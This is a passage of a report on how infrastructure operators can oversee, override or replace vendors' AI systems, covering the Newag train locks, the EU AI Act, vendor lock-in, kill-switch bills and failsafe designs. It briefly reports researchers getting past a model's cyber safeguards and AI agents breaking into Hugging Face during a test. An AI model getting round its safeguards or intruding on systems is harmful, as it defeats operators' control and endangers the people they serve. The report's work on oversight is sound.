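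The ruling is most useful to operators with embedded or on-site software. It seems to let a European water company study a control product it bought and disable a malfunctioning AI feature, whatever the contract says about reverse engineering. But the right to correct errors does not include access to the key that the maker uses to sign its firmware.

The ruling helps much less with weights, because a decompiler can recover readable instructions from software but no tool can turn a model's millions of numbers back into reasons. EU law has also not settled whether weights count as a computer program. If they do, retraining a model to remove a fault could be a permitted correction, although the vendor would argue that a biased model is working as designed and contains no error. If copyright does not protect weights, the operator needs no permission under copyright law to alter them, but the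 licence still binds it. The same doubt exists in the United States, where vendors usually deliver weights inside software that copyright clearly protects, so the same lock covers both.

### The Newag trains

A long dispute in Poland shows what can happen when an operator and an independent workshop try to get around a manufacturer's software, although the case involved conventional control software, not AI.

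Newag makes the Impuls, an electric train used by regional railways. In 2022 some of these trains would not start, in several cases after a workshop other than Newag's had serviced them. A regional railway in south-west Poland turned to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), and to Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers. *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that their analysis found software in some trains that was set to lock them under certain conditions. One lock took effect after a train had stood still for too many days, and another used satellite positioning to recognise rival workshops. Other reported triggers were a part without a Newag-approved serial number, according to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*, and a distance of one million kilometres, according to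 Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*.

404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported that after hackers got the trains running again, the trains' manufacturer, Newag, demanded that the railway take them out of service.

Newag denies that it programmed any such locks. Its own account, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and reliable trains build its reputation. The point about reputation is somewhat persuasive, but the 5% figure is less so, because a small line of business can still be profitable enough to protect. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, Newag also says that an independent expert from a research institution audited the software and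 found no evidence of the alleged mechanisms. Newag commissioned that audit, so the findings of a court-appointed expert would be more convincing. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reports that three more trains locked up later, and that Newag at first refused to unlock them and then gave in. iFixit campaigns for the right to repair, so it is not neutral either.

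Newag has brought two lawsuits against SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector. It claims more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. The Warsaw case opened on 28 August 2024, and Newag has conceded that the hackers did not modify the trains' software (Woźniak, *Newag admits*). SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the time the trains stood idle (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*).

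Poland's competition authority opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. In March 2024 the country's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a regional government's contract for 17 Newag trains, looking for technical devices of this kind, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. Both lawsuits were still running in May 2026. By then Newag had also asked the Polish parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had raised the matter in parliament and on social media, so that it could take her to court. The committee due to consider the request cancelled its meeting, according to Super Biznes' *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls*.

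If the hackers are right, the railways could not make their trains move even though they owned them and had drivers in the cabs. An operator can overrule a vendor's AI only if the equipment responds to the operator's commands, and a lock in the controller takes away that ability as well as the ability to make repairs. *Top System* appears to help a railway that wants to know why its train won't start, but two years of litigation is a heavy burden for using such a right. The people who examined the trains face claims of more than 11.5 million złoty, and an integrator will notice this when a utility asks it to open up a vendor's model.

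### Certified configurations and the rules for operators

In many safety-related systems, the approval covers only one configuration. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, engineers should analyse the effects of a proposed change before making it and repeat any tests it affects. An operator that retrains a model inside a certified system may therefore need new approval.

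This caution has a good technical basis. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), reports that engineers who upgraded nuclear safety systems in the 1990s found the new digital code too large to verify by mathematical proof. Much of the evidence that such software is safe comes from testing a specific version, so a new version needs new evidence. According to the briefing, machine learning is easier to verify than generative AI. But CISA and its partners caution that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of OT, and that current technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing. An operator that retrains its model may therefore have no settled test for the new version.

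Regulators can reduce the problem by approving changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the manufacturer of an AI medical device submit a plan of future modifications and, once the agency approves the plan, make them without a new application. Only the manufacturer can use the plan, however, so it does not help a hospital that wants to do its own retraining.

The *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* briefing also notes that sector regulators' rules typically bind the owners and operators of infrastructure, not their equipment suppliers. Those suppliers sell to every sector, and only a few sectors have such a regulator. A working group of suppliers supported the research, and the briefing is not an official ISA position, but here it only describes how the US system works. An electricity regulator can penalise a distributor for a fault that only the vendor can repair. The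 rule binds the vendor only if the distributor has written it into the contract, and a vendor whose customers are mostly in unregulated sectors has little reason to accept that clause. If the vendor refuses, the distributor can comply only by working around the model or giving it up.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, which is usually the vendor. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists many of these. They include AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III also covers AI that triages emergency calls or patients. Many medical devices with AI count as high-risk separately, through product-safety law.

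Much infrastructure AI falls outside these categories. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. A model that forecasts demand, the most common use among utilities, will usually not qualify. The distributor's scoring model may or may not qualify, since it helps protect the grid from overload but is mainly used to decide who bears the shortage. Railway AI is also largely excluded, because Annex III lists road traffic but not rail, and the Act leaves rail equipment to rail legislation. Even if the software in the Newag trains had been AI, the duties described below would not have applied to it directly.

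Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. This is the most valuable part of the Act for the operator. A vendor would have trouble complying if it sold a high-risk controller whose AI nobody could switch off.

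Article 26 sets out what the operator must do. It has to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- make sure the input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an operator that has reason to think a system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It can suspend use safely only if it has a fallback. The article does not entitle the operator to correct the model.

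Article 25 discourages operators from changing a vendor's model. An operator that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system legally replaces the vendor as the provider of that particular system. A modification is substantial if the vendor did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. If the distributor's model is high-risk, raising the weight of medical need within a range that the vendor documented should not make the distributor the provider. Retraining the model on the distributor's own storm records could well do so. Adding a rule to the distributor's own switching software to protect feeder 37 probably would not, because it leaves the vendor's system unchanged.

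As provider, the distributor would need a quality management system, a conformity assessment and technical documentation that describes, among other things, how the model was trained. Providers of most infrastructure systems can carry out the assessment themselves. The documentation is harder, because only the vendor knows much of what has to go into it. Article 25 obliges the vendor to supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, subject to protection for its trade secrets. But that duty arises only once the operator has modified the system, and the operator needs the access to modify it.

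The rule is still defensible because someone has to be responsible for an altered system, and the company that altered it is the obvious candidate. Vendors can also make the rule less restrictive. A change the vendor planned for does not count as substantial, so a vendor could include retraining on local data in its original assessment, with limits and tests, and let its customers do it.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. The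 exemption gives private operators another reason not to change an older model that works tolerably well.

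## How dependence on a vendor builds up, and what happens when the service changes or stops

An operator that cannot change a vendor's model may still be able to replace it. This is usually easiest in the first months of a contract and gets harder with every year of use, often without anyone deciding that it should. An operator depends on a vendor when it cannot change, repair or leave the system in the time it has without the vendor's cooperation. A distributor that needs nine months to switch is therefore in much more danger from a vendor that can stop tomorrow than from one that must give it two years' warning.

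### How dependence builds up

Suppose the distributor at first gets its feeder scores as a spreadsheet that a dispatcher reads during a shortage, so it could drop the product the next day. Over the following year, its programmers connect the scores to the switching software, the outage map and the text messages that warn customers. All these connections rely on the vendor's scale of 0 to 100 and its own codes for feeders. A rival's product might give probabilities from 0 to 1 and use different codes. Converting between the formats is trivial, but the distributor would have to rewrite and test every connection, and a mistake in the switching software could cut off the wrong customers.

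Meanwhile, the dispatchers report scores that look wrong, and the vendor uses their reports to tune the model to this grid. The vendor holds the tuned weights, so if the distributor leaves, the next product may do worse for the first few winters even if it is better in general. As a simple precaution, the distributor can keep a copy of every correction, because a new vendor could train on them.

Staff also lose the skills needed for the fallback. Dispatchers who used the rotation list to share out shortages retire, and their successors have worked only with the scores. The list also goes out of date as the distributor splits or renames feeders. This is probably the most dangerous kind of dependence, because nobody notices it until the scores stop.

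An operator that loses its manual skills does not necessarily gain AI expertise in their place. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Some said their organisation had little AI expertise and relied on outside experts or consultants. If such an operator also loses its manual skills, it has nobody to run the plant the old way or judge a new product. The study is about "shadow AI", meaning staff use of AI tools without approval. The interviewees reported no such use in safety-critical work, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI in a control room.

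When the contract comes up for renewal, leaving looks riskier than staying. A manager who switches vendors will get the blame if the new system fails in its first winter, but one who renews will probably have moved on before the dependence does harm. Each renewal adds several more years of connections and tuning, which makes leaving look even riskier the next time. Interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that five-year planning cycles and four-year regulatory cycles made it hard to take up new technology. These cycles would also delay a replacement. If a contract ends in the second year of a plan that has no money for a new system, the operator more or less has to renew.

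A customer can become dependent on a vendor even when the contract lets it leave early. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, gave a group led by the US software company Palantir a contract of up to seven years, worth up to £330 million. It covers the Federated Data Platform, which combines hospital data on things like waiting lists and operating theatres. The platform is mainly data software rather than an AI model, but dependence on it can build up in the same way. The contract has a break clause in 2027. That date is fixed, but every hospital that plans its operations with the platform adds to the time the NHS would need to leave.

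### Measuring the exposure

A simple sum shows how far dependence has gone:

exposed time = time to replace − notice − time the fallback can be sustained

If the result is negative, the exposed time is zero. Suppose the distributor needs 270 days to choose, connect and test another product, and its contract promises 60 days' notice before the service ends. Running the rotation list takes two extra dispatchers on standby every evening, which the distributor can cover with overtime for 30 days. Its exposed time is 270 − 60 − 30 = 180 days. For about six months, it would have neither the scores nor enough staff to run the fallback properly. It could still cut power to feeders, but its dispatchers would be tired and would do it badly.

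Gaining a day on any of the three terms shortens the exposure by a day, so the distributor should compare what it costs to gain a day on each. The costs below are invented, but their order is plausible.

| What the distributor buys | Cost | Exposed time with 60 days' notice in the present contract | Exposed time if the service stops without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 180 days | 240 days |
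| 120 more days of notice | $50,000 | 60 days | 240 days |
| 120 more days of fallback | $40,000 | 60 days | 120 days |
| A replacement that is ready 120 days sooner | $300,000 | 60 days | 120 days |

The longer fallback is the best value, because it mostly requires training other staff to use the rotation list and keeping the list up to date. Extra notice costs almost as little, but it doesn't help if the vendor goes bankrupt overnight. Faster replacement helps whether or not the service ends with warning, but the distributor has to pay to partly connect a rival product in advance.

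The order can differ elsewhere. A hospital that uses AI to sort thousands of scans falls back on radiologists, who are expensive and scarce, so paying for extra notice or a second supplier may cost less.

The measure also assumes that the operator starts looking for a replacement on the day the notice arrives, and that nobody else is looking. A board that takes 45 days to decide adds 45 days to the exposure. If 50 distributors lose the same product in the same week, they will compete for the same few integrators, and 270 days may turn into 400. Finally, the measure counts all days equally, although some are more dangerous than others. A distributor with ten shortage evenings a year should expect about five of them in 180 days, but it could get all ten if the exposure covers the winter, or none if it falls in spring and summer.

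### Silent changes, planned retirements and sudden withdrawals

A vendor can change a hosted model without notice while the service keeps running, so the operator sees no reason to switch to its fallback. One person interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and that customers can't tell which model they are using. Others said that vendors turned on new AI features or mentioned them only in small text. These complaints were about AI features in approved software generally, and it is unclear how often vendors of control-room products do the same.

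How much a silent change matters depends on how the operator uses the results. Suppose a new version of a model lowers every score by 10%. The distributor cuts the feeders with the lowest scores first, so the order of the cuts stays the same. But if a hospital raises a sepsis alarm at 60, a patient who would have scored 64 now scores 57.6 and no alarm sounds. The hospital could catch this by sending the model the same 50 stored cases every morning and comparing the scores with the previous day's. This check is harder with a large language model, because the wording of its answers may vary even when the model hasn't changed.

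In a *planned retirement*, the vendor announces when a model or product will end. The measure fits this case best, although the vendor often offers a successor, and testing a successor takes less time than replacing the whole product. If the distributor can test the successor in 80 days, its 60 days of notice and 30 days of fallback are enough. But notice gets shorter as it passes down the supply chain. If the developer of a general model gives the vendor 60 days and the vendor takes 20 of them to choose a successor before telling anyone, the distributor has only 40 days of notice. If it then has to replace the whole product, its exposed time is 200 days.

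In a *sudden withdrawal*, the vendor's service stops without notice. This can happen because the vendor goes bankrupt, is attacked or quarrels with the customer. The vendor may also have to obey a government, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who used it to defend software.

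Three days later, the company received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security and required the company to block all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

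The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and that other models on the market could do the same. It later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same weaknesses. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but an operator's position would have been the same whichever side was right. The order stopped every use of the model, although the government was concerned about only one.

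The government seems to have meant the block to be temporary. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

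The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often in routine programming work. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An operator that had tested Fable 5 in June would therefore have had to test it again in July, including what happens when the older model takes over.

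Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions any effect on operators of critical infrastructure. A serious effect is unlikely, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and hardly any operator could have built it into its work by then. The effect could have been much worse if the government had withdrawn a two-year-old model on which vendors had built dozens of products.

The distributor's 30-day fallback would have covered a 19-day outage, so replacing the product would have wasted money. But on 12 June nobody knew how long the suspension would last. A replacement would take 270 days, so if the suspension had turned out to be permanent, each day of waiting would have lengthened the distributor's exposure. A sensible compromise would be to begin the cheap steps at once, such as asking rival vendors for offers, and to sign nothing for the first two or three weeks.

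Controls to establish the nationality of AI users would have been of limited help, because the order also covered foreign nationals within the United States. An American hospital would still have had to take the model away from its foreign doctors and nurses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

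Customers had little claim to compensation. A legal analysis on Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the consequences. Many technology contracts have similar clauses. According to the analysis, hosting the model in the United Kingdom would not have helped British customers, because a company can remotely shut down its service in a foreign data centre. Remote shutdown depends on the vendor still having access to the copy. Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's copy of Claude, so that copy would have been harder to switch off than a model hosted in London.

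The suspension also shows a limit to trusting large vendors because of their reputation. Some of the people whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed had strong confidence in "big trusted vendors", and one argued that such companies depend on their reputation. Others worried about foreign ownership, unannounced changes and how vendors use customers' data. The interviews ended in April 2026, two months before the suspension, and the trusting comments were mostly about whether vendors would mishandle data. A vendor's need to protect its reputation is a fairly good reason to trust it with data, but not to assume its service will stay available. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep Fable 5 running, but switched it off within hours because the law required it to. Large developers of advanced models may even be more exposed to such orders than small vendors of specialised ones,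 since governments worry most about the most capable models. The Mondaq analysis accordingly suggests using older models where they are good enough for the job.

### Kill switches

In 2026, politicians in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed laws to make sure that somebody can shut down a dangerous AI system, usually with what they call a "kill switch". If the developer or the state controls the switch, using it causes an outage for a power grid or hospital that relies on the system, and the switch gives the operator no way to override the AI.

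The dispatcher who took feeder 37 off the list replaced one bad result, at a time she chose, and kept the others. A shutdown at the developer removes the good results along with the bad, and an official who cannot see the grid decides when it happens. If the order comes during a shortage, the distributor has to find its rotation list immediately. If the distributor disables the system itself, it also loses the scores, but it can first check that the rotation list is current and enough dispatchers are on duty.

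Shutdown by an outside party can still protect an operator. If an attacker took over a model that 50 distributors use, and most of them hadn't noticed, stopping the model centrally would prevent a lot of harm, provided that the distributors could run their grids without it. A working fallback is therefore more important when an outside party can shut the model down. Such a shutdown is also much easier for some systems than for others. The Mondaq analysis points out that a developer can easily disconnect customers from a data centre, but can shut down a model on a customer's own equipment only if the developer has some remote access.

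The US bill that has drawn the most attention is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The sponsors cited that incident and the export controls on Anthropic's models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The distributor's scoring model would be far too small to be covered, but a vendor's product built on a large general model would stop if that model did.

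Under Lieu's published draft, the Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to use that ability. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. They also include cases where a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for instance by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure. An incident at one water company could therefore lead to an order that cuts off every other customer of the model. The order would have to be proportionate, though, and might suspend only one account or one type of use.

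Operators get few rights under the draft. The developer must tell them about an order "to the extent practicable", which may mean after the service has stopped. When the department writes its rules, it must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Being able to return to an earlier version would be valuable to an operator, which may already have tested it, but the department only has to consider this. Operators have no right to petition against an order. The developer can petition within 48 hours, and the department then has five days to answer, but the order stays in force meanwhile. An operator would therefore need a fallback that lasts at least a week, even if the order was a mistake and the developer's petition succeeded.

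The bill would still improve on what happened in June 2026 in some respects. It lists what can trigger an order, and it requires the developer to try to warn its customers. When Anthropic objected to the export controls, it said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair legal process.

As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though probably with better prospects. His party won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and he joins its House leadership in January.

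The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill by the Republican John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill without a vote, which needs the consent of every senator. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His concern about how widely the rule might apply was reasonable, but a hospital would have more use for its own switch than for one the developer controls. A bill with the same name followed in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced nine days earlier,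 is milder and would have the US standards institute, NIST, write standards for controlling AI agents.

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of essential services. It would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down AI systems in data centres, or whole data centres, in an AI emergency, according to the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a campaign group that backs the proposal. The clause apparently did not pass the House of Commons, because ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The bill was in committee there in August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*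 (2026).

For an operator, the most worrying part of the British proposal is the power to close a whole data centre. The distributor's scoring model might share a building with the dangerous system and go down with it, even if nothing was wrong with the model or how the distributor used it. The maps and customer records that the distributor also needs for the rotation list might be in the same building. A fallback that depends on the same data centre would last zero days in such a shutdown, which would raise the distributor's exposed time from 240 days to 270.

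None of these proposals would give an operator its own way to shut down an AI system, and many organisations seem to lack one. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, which sells security software, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro. The survey covered organisations in general, so the share among infrastructure operators may be quite different.

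## Overriding an AI system without the vendor's help

An operator that wants to overrule or stop an AI system without the vendor's help has to build that ability into its plant before anything goes wrong. The dispatcher who took feeder 37 off the list needed five things, and an override can fail if any of them is missing.

### What a working override needs

| Need | At the distributor | If it is missing |
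|---|---|---|
| A signal that something is wrong | An alert when a feeder with medical equipment gets a low score | Nobody intervenes, because the scores look normal |
| Authority to act | A standing order that lets the dispatcher on duty change the list | She tries to reach a manager while the wrong feeders stay off |
| A control path that does not pass through the AI system | Switching software that takes her commands directly | Her command never reaches the switches if the vendor's server is down |
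| A fallback that is ready | An up-to-date rotation list | She can reject the scores but has no orderly way to choose feeders |
| People who can run the fallback | Dispatchers who have practised with the list | They work slowly and cut the wrong feeders |

The signal that a score is wrong is often the hardest to get, because a wrong score looks just like a right one. It has to come from something other than the model. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. The distributor could check the feeder scores against its register of customers with medical equipment.

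CISA and its partners also advise operators to compare a system's false positives with how common true positives are. The same comparison is useful for a check on the AI itself. Suppose one list of scores in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and an automatic check catches 90% of the bad lists but also flags 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 lists, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. A dispatcher who gets eleven false alarms for every real one will probably dismiss the next alarm. If the distributor reduces the false alarm rate to 0.1%, for instance by requiring two independent checks to agree, nearly half of the alarms would be real, but the stricter check would probably miss more bad lists.

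Authority to override an AI system depends on incentives as well as written rules. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide, before they connect an AI agent to real systems, who can stop it. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, it adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". A dispatcher who overrides a correct score and cuts power to a clinic will have to explain herself, while one who follows a wrong score can blame the software. The distributor can partly correct this imbalance by promising not to punish good-faith overrides, and by giving cases where dispatchers followed a wrong score the same scrutiny as cases where they overrode a correct one.

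The control path is easy to get wrong because many products put the "override" button on the vendor's web page, where it becomes unavailable when the vendor's service does. The distributor can test its control path by unplugging the connection to the vendor and trying to open and close a feeder. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. If the scores then reach the distributor as plain data, they affect a feeder only when the distributor's own equipment acts on them. The override path needs its own access controls, since an attacker could use it to turn off an AI system that works well.

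### The time condition

An override helps only if it takes effect before the harm does:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Suppose the distributor has already cut feeder 37, and the breathing machines on that line have 60-minute batteries. The dispatcher notices the mistake after 10 minutes. She takes 5 minutes to decide and 2 minutes to reconnect the feeder and cut another in its place. That totals 17 minutes, which leaves 43 minutes of battery.

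Suppose she cannot act until the vendor corrects the score, and the vendor takes four hours. The total becomes 17 + 240 = 257 minutes, and the power returns 197 minutes after the batteries run out. Four hours would be a respectable response time for most business software, but to restore power in time, the vendor would have to correct the score within 43 minutes, including at night and during the storm that caused the shortage.

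The distributor should use slow cases in this sum, not averages. If detection usually takes 10 minutes but sometimes takes 55, the slow-case total is 62 minutes and the override fails. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, includes "detection-to-containment latency" among its five criteria for judging a deployment. As its name suggests, this latency is measured from when somebody detects the fault, so an operator has to add the time before anyone noticed.

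The time condition also helps the dispatcher choose between overriding single scores and disabling the system. If she distrusts the scores for all ten feeders on the list and takes 5 minutes to check each one, the checks take 50 minutes. Adding the 10 minutes for detection uses up the hour before she has switched any feeders. If she instead takes 5 minutes to decide to drop all the scores, and 2 minutes per feeder to change over to the rotation list, she finishes in 10 + 5 + 20 = 35 minutes.

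Some failures cause harm faster than a person can intervene. A short circuit can wreck equipment in a fraction of a second, and a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to even the simplest signal. Engineers therefore leave the response to a protective relay, a device that measures the current and signals a circuit breaker to open when the current exceeds a limit. People still decide when the breaker should open, by choosing the limit months earlier. CISA and its partners warn that where an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice them, so automatic limits are also useful for somewhat slower processes.

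### Independent trips

The oldest way to protect a plant from its own controls is a separate system that shuts equipment down, or "trips" it. In a chemical plant or a power station, engineers call this a safety instrumented system. It works in three steps:

1. Its own sensor measures something dangerous, such as the pressure in a boiler.
2. Its own logic compares the reading with a fixed limit.
3. If the reading is over the limit, its own valve or breaker puts the equipment into a safe state.

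The AI system has no part in any of these steps, so it can't prevent the trip. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the International Society of Automation (ISA) briefing, reports that American nuclear plants in the 1990s had circuit boards that could shut down a reactor from full power without an operator.

The trip has to be truly separate from the AI system. If both read the same pressure sensor and it sticks at a normal value, neither will detect dangerous pressure. A trip also protects only against what it measures. An overload relay would protect feeder 37's cable but not the people on breathing machines, because cutting their power doesn't overload anything. Finally, a trip is useful only where stopping is safe, as it is for a boiler but not for a ventilator in intensive care.

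### A simple controller that takes over

For processes that have to keep running, engineers can use the "simplex" design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and logic that switches control between them.

For example, a vendor's AI system might run a water tower's pumps, filling the tower when electricity is cheap. The tower overflows when the water reaches 10 metres. The simple controller uses the old method of pumping when the level is low and stopping when it is high. The water rises by at most 0.1 metres a minute, the switching logic checks the level once a minute, and the inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close. In the worst case, the water rises 0.1 metres before the next check and another 0.5 metres while the valve closes, so the simple controller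 has to take over at 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 metres or lower. If it took over at 9.8 metres, the tower could overflow even if the simple controller worked correctly.

This design suits an operator who depends on a vendor, because nobody has to verify the AI system. Even if the vendor replaces the model without telling the waterworks, the tower won't overflow as long as the sensor, the valve and the simple controller work as the engineers assumed. The waterworks gives up the top 0.6 metres of storage in return.

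The difficulty is calculating the switching point. The simple controller has to take over while it can still recover, and engineers must understand the plant well to work out when that is. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic for a tank, but for a regional grid with thousands of generators and loads, it may be impossible without making the limits so tight that the AI system is hardly ever in charge.

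### The deterministic wrapper

The ISA briefing describes a related method, which engineers developed for a few control systems whose failure would be extremely serious. These systems used standard industrial controllers with too much code to verify, so the engineers surrounded each controller with a simple logic device that they could test completely. The controller could then operate freely within the limits the device imposed.

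A wrapper can block or reduce a command without including a second controller, for example by opening a valve to 60% when the command is for 90%. The distributor could write a wrapper that rejects any list with more than ten feeders, or any list that includes a feeder with registered medical equipment unless a dispatcher confirms it.

The engineers in the briefing put wrappers around ordinary control devices, not AI models. Applying the method to AI is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because a wrapper doesn't depend on how the system inside it works. But a wrapper stops only the problems its designers anticipated. A limit on how far a valve opens won't prevent a controller from opening and closing it fifty times an hour, which could burst a pipe even though every command is within the limit. A wrapper that counts feeders would have let through the scores calculated as if silent meters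 meant empty houses.

The briefing also proposes a "bright line" for what AI may do without a person. Generative AI should never act autonomously in the most critical systems, where a human "command broker" should make the decision. The briefing would let machine learning act by itself even there, because it can be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test it.

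This puts too much trust in determinism. The scoring model may give a silent meter the same wrong score every time, and a test will reveal the error only if someone thinks to leave out the readings. CISA and its partners are stricter. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure unless a human is in the loop, and their guidance covers both machine learning and language models. The bright line gives machine learning more freedom, unsurprisingly, since equipment suppliers who want to sell AI products helped develop it. But the suppliers have a point about tasks that are too fast for people, where machine learning inside a well-tested wrapper may be acceptable.

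### Advisory-only use

The simplest design is to have the AI system make recommendations and a person act through the ordinary controls, so that the person can override the system by ignoring it. CISA and its partners suggest putting such recommendations through the operator's existing process for approving changes.

A human reviewer catches an AI system's errors only if she has the time and information to check its recommendations. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and each takes 3 minutes to check. Checking them all would take ten hours, so she would have to approve at least 40 without checking them. The infrastructure operator would do better to send her only the recommendations that could do serious harm.

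The ISA briefing illustrates the lack of information with an invented incident. An operator sets the limit for an electric car charging station on the advice of an AI assistant. The forecast behind the advice is wrong, the cars draw more power than the feeder can carry, and the feeder disconnects. The operator could have rejected the advice but had no reason to. According to the briefing, a link to live grid data would have warned him sooner. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar imaginary case, in which a hurried grid operator accepts an unsafe switching action from a vendor's assistant because it seems to follow procedure.

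### Official advice on failsafes

CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set thresholds for making that switch, such as a minimum level of performance, and to make sure their safety and incident-response procedures cover how to bypass or replace the AI system. The guidance doesn't suggest values for the thresholds, which is sensible for a document that covers every sector but leaves small operators with the difficult task of choosing their own.

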